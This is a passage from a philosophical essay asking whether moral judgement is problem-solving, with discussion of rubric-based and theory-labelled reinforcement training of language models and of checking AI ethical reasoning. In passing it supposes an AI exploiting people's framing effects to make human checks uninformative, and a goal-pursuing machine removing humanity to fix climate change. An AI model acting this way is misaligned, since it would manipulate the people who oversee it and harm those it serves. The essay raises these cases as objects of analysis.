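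So a program can change how it represents a problem without any special mechanism for insight. But Kaplan had supplied both ways of seeing the box and set by hand how prominent each was at the start. The program chose between representations it already had, just as the model of reflective equilibrium chose among a fixed pool of sentences.

This limitation matters less for M than it might seem. McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, calls a solution creative if it uses concepts absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. M did not need to be creative in this sense, since she already knew what it was to be spontaneous. Her obstacle was jealousy. For Murdoch, the moral achievement is largely in overcoming such obstacles, and the chessboard puzzle doesn't involve any.

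The chessboard solver can also prove that the new representation is better by using it to settle the question, but M has no such proof for her new opinion of D. Murdoch acknowledged that some people would say M had deluded herself out of affection for her son. M could check part of her opinion, for instance by seeing whether D is as blunt with people she likes as with people she doesn't. But two observers who agreed about everything D said and did could still disagree about whether to call it rude or refreshingly direct.

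Kaplan and Simon therefore answer part of Murdoch's argument. They make it plausible that coming to see something differently is sometimes a step in a search, but they do not show that M was searching for a solution to anything. Her goal could be described as seeing D accurately. Murdoch thought that nobody ever finishes this task, since M could always see D more justly, but an endless task can still be problem-solving, as when an engineer keeps improving an engine. M was solving a problem if the term covers every effort to understand someone better, but not if it means finding out what to do, as it does for most of the programs for ethics, and in that sense much of moral life lies outside their scope.

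### Skilled conduct

M had to make an effort to see D justly, but kind people often respond well without effort. They notice that someone at dinner is embarrassed, and change the subject. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus complain that philosophers have neglected responses like this and studied moral judgements instead. Psychologists did much the same. In *The psychological foundations of everyday morality and moral expertise* (2005), Narvaez and Lapsley write that for almost fifty years researchers on moral development pictured the child as a "naïve philosopher".

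The Dreyfus brothers, a philosopher and an engineer, think people acquire ethical skill in five stages, the same way they learn to drive or play chess.

| Stage | How the person decides | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows strict rules about features that anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Follows maxims about features that take experience to recognise | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
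| Competent | Chooses a plan and considers only what matters to it | Works out on a bend that the car is going too fast, then works out how to slow down |
| Proficient | Sees at once what the situation calls for, but has to think about how to do it | Senses that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Responds at once | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without noticing |

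Their ethical example is a child who learns never to lie. A killer asks the child where a friend is hiding, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. The child feels regret and adopts a maxim that allows lying when the truth might seriously hurt someone. This maxim leads to regrets too. Eventually, with enough experience, the person tells the truth or lies as the situation demands, without consulting any rule. The brothers conclude that an expert normally "does not solve problems". (They also claim that no set of principles could capture what the expert has learned, which is a separate question.)

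To show how little an expert needs to deliberate, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that came as beeps, about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he was not consciously comparing lines of play. But the brothers tested only one player, and his success does not show what his brain was doing during those five seconds.

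Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus still see a role for deliberation. They recommend that a clinician who feels pulled equally towards two responses gather more information until one seems clearly right. Even when the response seems obvious, a wise clinician will go back over how they came to see the case this way and talk to colleagues who see it differently. An expert should fall back on principles, as a beginner does, only when a case is unlike any before it, and the brothers expect the result to be crude. They disagree with Dewey, who thought that good people would be more perplexed by complicated situations. A chess grandmaster notices more in a position than a weaker player does, but may need less time over it.

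The comparison of ethics with chess and driving is weakest on what counts as success. A driver who takes a bend too fast will skid, and a chess player who attacks too soon will lose. In ethics, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus say, expert performance means doing what accepted ethical experts do and approve. They admit that this definition is circular but deny that it is viciously so.

The history of medicine gives some reason for doubt. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. A young doctor in 1960 could have learned to reassure a dying patient and change the subject with perfect timing, won the approval of every senior colleague, and so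 counted as an ethical expert by the brothers' standard.

The brothers do allow that people may criticise the customs of their community, but they say such criticism needs an independent source of justification, which they do not try to provide. Such criticism also requires somebody to step back from the skilled response and ask whether it is right, which looks much like the reasoning that experts supposedly leave behind. The brothers describe convincingly how people come to act fluently, but their case that fluent action is the highest form of ethics is weaker.

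### The claim that thinking is not problem-solving

The Dreyfus brothers say that experts seldom solve problems. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, whom Hubert Dreyfus influenced, rejected the whole idea that cognition consists of representing a situation and reasoning about it. Varela, in *Ethical Know-How*, calls his alternative "enaction" and describes cognition as the ability to get along, with a body, in a world that is inseparable from what that body can sense and do. The argument behind the enactive view runs roughly as follows:

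1. A problem solver needs a situation that is already divided into relevant features, possible steps and a goal.
2. The world does not come divided up in this way. Sugar is food to a bacterium because of how the bacterium keeps itself alive, and a chemist could describe the sugar completely without mentioning food.
3. A living creature makes some things relevant by acting, sensing the effects and maintaining itself.
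4. This activity is what thinking basically is, and a creature can only have problems because it is already engaged in it.
5. So an account of thinking as problem-solving takes for granted the very thing that it should explain.

Varela and two co-authors therefore proposed in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that intelligence is the capacity to enter a shared world of significance, not to solve problems. This directly challenges the first of the three claims, that thinking is problem-solving.

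In ethics, Varela drew on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius, who remarked that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm. Good people extend this immediate concern to situations less and less like that one. For Varela, ethics is closer to wisdom than to reason, and wisdom shows in what people do without deliberating. RSA's *The embodiment of life* (2011) connects his view with a story about Gandhi, who lost a sandal on the track as his train pulled away. He at once threw the other after it so that whoever found the first would have a pair.

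In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon observes that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and so assume that someone has already identified the problem. A machine that set out to solve climate change by getting rid of human beings would be good at achieving its goal but would have misunderstood the problem. Cannon suggests making machines more like us, with bodies and surroundings of their own, so that the same things become relevant to them as to us. An enactive theorist can therefore accept that something non-living might reason about ethics, although many would doubt that a machine with nothing at stake could.

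Defenders of the problem-solving view usually reply that quick responses may come from earlier, slower computation. Newell held both that people think in problem spaces and that they acquire skills by practice. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), an account of his research, lists the two theories side by side, and Soar combines them. When Soar's rules don't determine the next step, it sets itself a subgoal and searches. If the search succeeds, it stores a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the result. The next time those features appear, it applies the rule immediately. Similarly, a clinician might work out after a disastrous conversation that it is better to sit down before giving bad news, and ten years later do so without thinking.

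Gandhi's gesture may be like this too. It was immediate, but also a neat solution, since one sandal is no use to anybody. He may have thought so often about what poor people lacked that he no longer needed to think about it on the platform.

This does not explain responses that nobody ever worked out. Small children comfort someone who is crying without ever having compared comforting with the alternatives. A defender can reply that they learned to respond from many examples, as an artificial neural network does by gradually adjusting the strengths of its connections. The memorial page *Francisco J. Varela* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the computational view could not explain even elementary abilities such as walking and seeing objects. Engineers have since trained neural networks to control walking robots and recognise objects, so Varela was too pessimistic about computation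 in general, even if he was right about programs that follow explicit rules.

But this reply gives up the claim that all thinking is problem-solving. A network that goes straight from a situation to a response may be computing, but it is not generating possible answers and testing them against a goal. One could say that the search took place earlier, during training, but then the person who responds now is not searching. So computation may be able to produce good conduct even if some thinking is not problem-solving.

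The enactive argument, too, has a gap, which lies between its third and fourth steps. Creatures may need to be alive and active before anything can matter to them, but it does not follow that everything they do afterwards is more of the same activity. The woman who refused dialysis cared how she died because she was a living person with a brother she remembered. Once she and her clinician were comparing dialysis at home with a month's trial, they were looking for an option that met certain conditions, and the enactive theorist has not shown that this was not problem-solving.

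### Whose problem it is

The woman's decision was also her own in a way that a chess problem never is. If I can't finish a chess problem, a friend can solve it for me. But in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that ethical dilemmas are problems for particular people, and not just for anyone who faces a similar situation.

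An older example from Peter Winch, about Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, makes this clearer. Captain Vere condemns a well-liked sailor to hang for striking and killing an officer who had falsely accused him. Winch wrote in 1965 that he could not have done so in Vere's place, but that he did not think Vere had decided wrongly. If Winch's position is consistent, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson were mistaken to hold that whatever reasons justify my action must justify it for everyone to whom they apply.

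A programmer might try to include the decision-maker's character among the facts of the case, so that the program gave one answer for Vere and another for Winch. Winch would probably object that neither man could supply this information beforehand, because each finds out what he can and cannot do by deciding. That seems true of some decisions, such as whether to forgive a parent. It is less convincing for Vere's decision, because Billy Budd could reasonably complain if his life depended on what his captain discovered about himself.

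Sparrow also thinks that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a woman who nursed her own dying father says "You will be sorry if you don't go", her words carry more weight than they would on a printed card, because she knows what she is talking about and is answerable for saying it. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow concludes that machines could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

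Part of her authority comes from evidence, though. She has seen how people feel after a death, and a program that drew on thousands of accounts of bereavement might predict regret better than she could. People also learn a good deal about ethics from books by authors whose lives they know nothing about. The other part of her authority is her willingness to answer for what she says, which is harder to replace. If she is wrong, her friend can reproach her, and she can apologise.

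Alison Hills gives a different reason for not handing an ethical question to someone else. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and has recently begun to wonder whether it is wrong. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is. Eleanor believes the friend and thinks no more about it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she does not understand why.

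Hills defines this understanding by what a person can do with it. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and put it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons for themselves, and do the same in a similar case where the details are different. A junior clinician who accepts a patient's refusal only because a senior colleague said to has done the right thing, but will have no idea what to do next week about a patient whose refusal rests on a false rumour. Hills thinks that understanding matters for its own sake as well, because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. (Whether an AI system does so is partly a matter for experiment.)

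If she is correct, a computer that gave only the answer, however reliably, would leave some of the work undone. The question may still be a problem, but its solution has to include the reasons, much as mathematicians want a proof as well as a correct answer.

People often ask each other for moral advice, and we do not usually think less of them for it. Paulina Sliwa argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that relying on such advice can be perfectly good conduct. Someone who knows that anger is distorting their judgement may do better to trust a calm friend than to work out the answer alone. Hills can accept much of this, because she distinguishes taking someone's word for a moral claim from treating what they say as advice to think over. She and Sliwa disagree about people who act on a friend's word without seeing why it is right.

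A program could offer either a recommendation or reasons. Suppose it recommends that the clinician accept the woman's refusal of dialysis, and after her death the daughter asks why nobody tried harder. "The program recommended it" would be a poor answer, and so would "my colleague told me to". But the program might instead have pointed out that the woman understood her choices and dreaded dying as her brother had, and the clinician might have agreed after thinking it over. The clinician could then give the daughter these reasons and answer for the decision, even though the program raised them first.

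## Whether an ethical answer can be checked

A clinician who takes reasons from a program or a colleague still has to judge whether they are good. In Newell and Simon's terms, the clinician needs a goal test. The farmer can see that the wolf, the goat and the cabbage are all on the far bank, but it is less obvious how the clinician could check whether accepting the woman's refusal of dialysis was right.

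### Four possible tests

One possible way to check an ethical answer is to ask people who know more. In *Why Ethics Classes Don't Give Answers*, Schultz (2026) describes students in a medical ethics course who could not decide how to treat an incapacitated patient and suggested leaving the matter to the attending physician. When he asked what they would do if they were the attending physician, they looked dismayed. Somebody eventually has to decide without deferring to someone else. Agreement among experts is good evidence if the experts are reliable, and we can check a weather forecaster's reliability by comparing the forecasts with the weather. With ethicists, we can check that they know the facts, argue clearly and have nothing to gain. These checks help, but the doctors who used to agree on keeping cancer diagnoses from patients could have passed them.

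The clinician might instead ask whether a decision fits with everything else they believe. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, imagine an AI that detects moral facts as a microscope detects bacteria. They point out that we could check its answers only by their consistency with our other values, principles and judgements about cases. We could reject the machine if it got easy cases wrong. If it got them right and then recommended forcing dialysis on the woman, we would have to decide whether to trust it over our own considered view. We can't use coherence to decide that unless some of our judgements already deserve trust, and reflective equilibrium can also end in more than one coherent view.

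Coherence is much better at exposing bad arguments. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked her readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist, who will die if they disconnect themselves. Most people think they may disconnect, although the violinist has a right to life. So a right to life does not by itself settle what other people must do to keep someone alive. Schultz credits Thomson with showing this even to people who reject her conclusions about abortion.

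A clinician could also try to check an ethical answer by waiting to see what happens. In 1973 a gas explosion burned most of the body of a young Texan, Dax Cowart, who asked repeatedly to be allowed to die. His doctors treated him anyway. He became a lawyer, married, and said he was glad to be alive, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong to overrule him. Anyone who thinks his later happiness vindicates the doctors has already decided that happiness matters more than consent. In practice, a clinician who asks patients afterwards whether they regret a decision will also hear only from the survivors.

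The last candidate is a fair procedure. John Rawls described two kinds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A criminal trial aims to convict only the guilty, so a jury can follow every rule and still get the wrong result. A series of fair bets has no correct result beyond whatever the bets produce. Suppose the clinician explains the treatment, checks that the woman understands, makes sure nobody is pressing her, waits a day and then does as she says. If this procedure is like a trial, we still need another way to tell whether the result is right, but if it is like fair betting, accepting her refusal is right because she made the decision in this way.

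I think procedure is the most usable of the four, because a second clinician could confirm from the notes that each step took place. But it assumes that a competent adult should have the last word, and a clinician who gives health more weight rejects that assumption.

### Problems with no stopping rule

In 1973, the year of Simon's paper on ill-structured problems, two professors at Berkeley published a more pessimistic one. Horst Rittel was a design theorist and Melvin Webber a city planner. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* they contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty or choosing the route of a freeway. (By "wicked" they meant tricky, not evil.) Several of the ten properties that they listed concern the goal test:

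- Nobody can state the problem definitively. Someone who describes poverty as a lack of schooling has already half chosen the solution.
- There is no stopping rule. A planner could always try to do better, and stops because time, money or patience has run out.
- Solutions are good or bad, not true or false. Many people are entitled to judge them, and they judge by different interests and values.
- There is no final test. A freeway has effects for decades, and the later ones may outweigh the earlier ones.
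- Every attempt counts, because a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then take it away.

Simon's satisficer has a stopping rule, but Rittel and Webber would say that "good enough" comes from the planner, not the problem. Similarly, another conversation with the woman might always reveal something, and the clinician stops when the appointment ends or the woman's kidneys fail.

Their description fits public policy better than it fits the care of individual patients. They held that every wicked problem is essentially unique, but many patients refuse dialysis, and a clinician can learn from earlier refusals. Their account is also compatible with ethical claims being true. "Frightening her into hospital would be a bad plan" may be true. People can also compare answers without a final test, since a route that demolishes fifty homes is better than one that demolishes five hundred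 and carries the same traffic. If ethics is like this, people can find better answers but cannot tell from the problem itself when they have finished.

### When the right choice leaves something owing

Suppose the clinician found the best action and took it. Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that this might still not resolve the problem. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can get the Greek fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter. Williams thought Agamemnon could be in agony afterwards without doubting that he chose the better course.

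Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. If I believe that a meeting is on Tuesday and then learn that it is on Wednesday, I drop the first belief entirely. But if I break a promise to a friend because I stopped to help at an accident, I still owe the friend an explanation, and perhaps more. The promise keeps some of its force even though I was right to break it, and philosophers call this a moral remainder.

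Such cases seem to lead to a contradiction. Let $O(a)$ mean that someone ought to do $a$, and $\Diamond a$ that they can:

1. $O(a)$: I ought to keep the promise.
2. $O(b)$: I ought to help at the accident.
3. $\neg\Diamond(a \land b)$: I cannot do both.
4. If I ought to do each of two things, I ought to do both, so $O(a \land b)$.
5. Whatever I ought to do, I can do, so $\Diamond(a \land b)$, which contradicts step 3.

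Many philosophers escape by denying that both obligations were real. Williams kept them both and rejected the principle in step 4.

A critic can reply that people often regret things without having left any duty undone. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a consenting patient may be sorry about the leg, but has nothing to apologise for. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether anyone is entitled to complain. The friend can complain, at least until I explain, but the surgeon's patient cannot. The woman who refused dialysis chose for herself and cannot complain that the clinician listened, though her daughter may be owed a conversation. So Williams seems right about promises, but it is less clear how far his point extends. Where it does hold, a solver that discards every rejected option loses information that determines what the person should do next. A programmer could fix this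 by having the program list the outstanding claims along with its recommendation.

Ruth Barcan Marcus addressed a different worry, that a moral code which generates dilemmas must be inconsistent. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), she described a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards. If one player turns up the ace of hearts and the other the two of clubs, the rules give opposite results. But the deck could be in an order where this never happens, and the players could then follow both rules for the whole game. Marcus therefore called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. By this definition, "keep your promises" and "help at accidents" are consistent, because there could be a world where nobody comes across an accident on the way to an appointment.

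If Marcus is right, a programmer whose system derives two incompatible duties need not conclude that one of its principles is false, because the search may have no state that passes the goal test. She also argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions to make such conflicts rarer. A kidney clinic, for example, could ask patients what they want long before their kidneys fail. However, her standard of consistency is lenient. Rules that clash almost every day still count as consistent if people could follow them all in some possible world, so meeting the standard is only weak evidence that a moral code is good.

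### Options on a par

The woman had two acceptable plans, a month's trial of dialysis at home and care without dialysis. Suppose that neither is better than the other. It would be natural to conclude that they are equally good, or else that nobody can compare them. Ruth Chang argued in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that both conclusions can be wrong. Applied to this case, her argument runs as follows:

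1. Improve the trial slightly, by having the nurse come at a more convenient hour. If the two plans had been exactly equal, the improved trial would now be better than care without dialysis. It does not seem to be, so they were not equal.
2. Imagine a terrible version of care without dialysis, in which nobody treats the woman's pain. The trial is clearly better than that, so the two are comparable.
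3. Improve the terrible version a little at a time until it becomes the care that the clinic really offers. No step so small could turn two comparable options into incomparable ones.
4. So the original plans are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. Chang says that they are "on a par".

The third step is the weak point, because by similar reasoning a heap of sand would still be a heap with only one grain left. The philosopher John Broome prefers to treat such comparisons as vague, so that it is indeterminate which option is better. Either way, there is no single best plan for the clinician to find.

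A program that gives each option a single number cannot represent parity, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It could instead use a range of weights. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. In the earlier scoring of a patient's refusal, where $w$ is the weight of health, accepting the refusal scored $10 - 8w$, explaining again scored $8 - 3w$, and pressing scored $2 + 7w$. Suppose that any weight from 0.3 to 0.5 is reasonable. At 0.3, accepting scores higher than explaining, 7.6 to 7.1, but at 0.5 it scores lower, 6.0 to 6.5. Adding 0.1 to the score for accepting reverses neither result, as Chang's argument requires. Pressing scores lower than explaining throughout the range. The program could therefore rule out pressing and return the other two options, although someone would have to say which weights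 are reasonable.

In later work, Chang argues that a person who faces options on a par can commit to one of them, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. If so, the woman who decides to be someone who dies at home creates a reason by deciding, rather than finding the answer through a search. A program that tossed a coin for her would pick an acceptable plan, but she would not have committed to it.

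### What mathematicians can check

Mathematics is the clearest example of a subject where people can check an answer without knowing how anyone found it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had also released versions of all ten proofs in Lean, with no unproved steps. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check each step against the rules of logic. Checking an answer can take much less time than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an OpenAI model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours went to formalising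 and verifying it.

OpenAI's newest release also shows what happens when checking is incomplete. On 6 October 2026 it announced 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from posing roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Nobody seems to have defended the sign error, and there is nothing left to argue about once someone points out a mistake like that.

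Even a complete formal proof in Lean doesn't establish that the formal statement captures what mathematicians wanted to know, or that the result matters. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Like Hills's Eleanor, he might come to know that the result is true without understanding why.

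A computer can check that a verdict follows from the doctrine of double effect as rigorously as it checks a theorem. The doctrine itself is unproven, but so are the axioms that mathematical proofs start from. The important difference is that mathematicians mostly accept the same axioms, and where they have a choice they can explore both alternatives, as they do with geometries that keep or drop Euclid's rule about parallel lines. When ethical premises conflict over whether to treat the woman, the clinician can act on only one of them.

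### Training with a checker, and with a rubric

Checkable answers matter a great deal to the developers of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. One way to improve such a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version the training goes like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer.
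2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group, and adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the model moves towards the correct attempt and away from the others.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, but somebody has to have a checker. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced it with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For each question, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model in training then produced 16 answers, and another model acted as judge. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and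 $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A verifiable reward is the special case of grading by criteria in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the correct one. In one medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The criteria include using the right formula, recommending about 150 units in the first four hours, and explaining why a doctor would not correct the whole deficit at once.

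A rubric for the woman's refusal might look like this, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each label. They phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that she knows she will probably die without dialysis | Essential | 1.0 |
| Asks why she is refusing | Essential | 1.0 |
| Offers at least one other plan | Important | 0.7 |
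| Considers what to tell her daughter | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids exaggerating the danger to frighten her | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An answer that does everything except mention the daughter scores $3.6 / 3.9 \approx 0.92$, whether it recommends accepting her refusal or trying again to persuade her. MoReBench, a test of models' moal reasoning, can likewise give equal scores to opposite conclusions. If the rubric gains an essential criterion, "recommends accepting an informed refusal", the answer that recommends accepting scores $4.6 / 4.9 \approx 0.94$ and the one that recommends trying again scores $3.6 / 4.9 \approx 0.73$. A rubric writer who put saving her life first could reverse these scores by writing a different criterion, and the training would work just as well. In ethics, the reward measures how closely the judge thinks an answer matches what the rubric's writer wanted.

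In the version that worked best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that is itself scored with rubrics by doctors, this version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's mark without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7 per cent. Because those questions have known answers, they provide a check on the model's improvement that doesn't depend on a rubric. Ethics lacks such a check, since nobody has an ethics exam whose answer key is beyond dispute.

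In one comparison on HealthBench, models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 per cent, against 32.0 per cent for rubrics written without them. Part of the benefit therefore came from someone having already answered the question well. Only 377 of the 20,166 medical examples concerned ethics, so the overall gains are weak evidence about ethical questions.

Rubrics can still be useful in ethics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is right. A rubric could likewise penalise a model for not asking the woman for her reasons, and people who disagree about the conclusion might well agree that this was a fault.

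### Training towards a chosen theory

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, tried to give ethics an answer key by fixing the moral theory in advance. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned about each dilemma as a utilitarian (who aims at the most good), as a deontologist (who asks about duties and what one must never do), and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what kind of person to be). Its conclusions became the labels. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

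The pair kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories did not all agree, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately for each theory. For each answer, the model gained 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also gained 0.3 for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Choosing the labelled action and using five of the words would score $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$. Using enough of the words could raise the score for the wrong action to $-1 + 2 = 1$, which is still below the 3 points for the labelled action alone.

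On the 50 test dilemmas, the best scores during training were these:

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned that way.

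The pair calculated how often the model's choices matched each theory, then rescaled the three results to add up to 1. The rescaling can magnify differences, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer in 96 per cent of the dilemmas. They also picked each model's best point in training by its score on the test dilemmas. This makes the deontological model look better, because it peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

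Even so, the utilitarian result is good evidence that a model can apply a learned pattern of judgement to dilemmas it was not trained on. But the answer key came from another model's view of what each theory requires, so the score measures agreement with that view. The same method also moved one model towards killing the wounded soldier and another towards sparing him. Most people would want to know which model is right, and the reward assumes an answer to that question.

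### Trusting the method instead

If no one can check the answers directly, perhaps we can trust the method that produces them. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI, considers this in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. He suggests that philosophy may be a very slow but general way of solving problems, which people use when they have no better method. In one respect he calls it the opposite of mathematics, where a proof ends a debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

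Dai compares philosophy to a kind of idealised computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its output. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is correct. But someone watching never knows whether the current output is final. Medical opinion on whether to tell patients they have cancer, for example, has already reversed once. Most of us think the later view is right, but we can't tell from the history alone that it won't change again.

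He also doubts that we could safely train an AI to copy the method. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and being changed by them in ways that affect how one proposes and evaluates ideas. A model might learn to evaluate arguments from examples, but there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's head. A copy that behaved well on every test might still reach conclusions that the philosopher would not. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested building better and better models and trusting them more if they kept agreeing with one another and with human reasoning. Dai replied that they might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. The same objection applies to a panel of human experts.

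Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful, partly because people presumably know some things about philosophy, and an AI could imitate whatever enables them to know these things. That is a good reason to think competent AI philosophers are possible, but it doesn't give us a way to recognise one.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, accepts much of Dai's worry. He contrasts ethics with forecasting. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040, but we can grade the same forecaster on next month's events. We never get such feedback in ethics. People may reach a consensus, but that does not show the consensus is right.

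Carlsmith responds that we may only need an AI to extend our moral concepts to new cases in ways we would endorse on reflection, rather than in the objectively correct way, which may not exist. When people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for instance, he thinks they may want an answer reached by their own way of reasoning, even if other ways are no less correct. This gives us a standard to check an AI against. He suggests collecting examples of excellent human reasoning, having the best human judges evaluate what AIs produce, inspecting how the AIs reach their conclusions, and letting them reflect under safe conditions to see where they end up. He expects that capable AIs will eventually know how to reason as we would wish, but thinks it will be harder to make sure that they do.

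This target is more modest and probably easier to reach. But Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different conclusions however long they reflected, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts. Human judgement is also hard to use as a check because an AI might know that people will give one answer if asked one way and the opposite answer if asked another way. The AI could not then settle which way of asking was manipulative just by asking them. Clinicians already face a small version of this problem. If the clinician can predict that the woman will agree to dialysis when she hears about the extra years first, and refuse when she hears about the needles first, her answer cannot show which way of telling her was fair.

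## Whether ethical judgement can be captured in a finite procedure

Carlsmith hopes that an AI could learn to extend our moral concepts to new cases as we would ourselves. People manage this with very little instruction. After watching colleagues bully a few patients into treatment, a young clinician can usually recognise bullying in a conversation unlike any of those. The philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy both deny that moral judgement depends on rules that a programmer could write down. Their view does not rule out a program that does what the clinician does, because a procedure can be finite without being a set of rules that anyone could state.

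### Missing a party

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) follows Aristotle in comparing virtue to perception. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires. Philosophers often explain such a person's actions with a "practical syllogism", which combines a general premise about what to pursue with a particular premise about the situation. McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend:

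1. This person cares about the welfare of their friends.
2. They notice that one friend is in trouble and open to being comforted.
3. So they miss the party and talk to the friend.

That makes sense of the action, but it would make equal sense of someone who comforted the friend while believing that they ought to be elsewhere. To show that a good person would have acted this way, we also have to explain why concern for the friend prevailed over any other concern that might have applied that evening. A fixed ranking of a good person's concerns, or one ranking for each type of situation, would explain this, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw up such rankings in advance for everything life may bring. He thinks that the good person simply sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and the other facts may not count at all. A brave person, he says, does not weigh the danger against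 the reasons to stay, because here and now the danger is no reason to leave.

McDowell claims that however subtle we made our ethical rules, we would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically struck us as wrong, and not because we had changed our minds. For example, we might start with the rule "miss a party if a friend is in trouble". Some friends in trouble want to be left alone, so we add an exception. Then the party turns out to be a farewell for someone who is dying, or the friend turns out to be in trouble every week. We could add clauses for these cases too, but if McDowell is right, the longer rule would eventually fail as well.

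He gives little argument for this. He says that it should seem quite implausible, to anyone without a certain prejudice, that any adult's moral outlook could be written down as principles for a person to apply. The longest section of the paper attacks that prejudice, which is the idea that people can judge rationally and consistently only if they are guided by a rule that someone could state. The attack relies on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. His numbers up to 1000 fitted our rule, but they also fitted the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Asking him what he was doing would not have helped, since he could have said "adding 2" and meant it in his own way.

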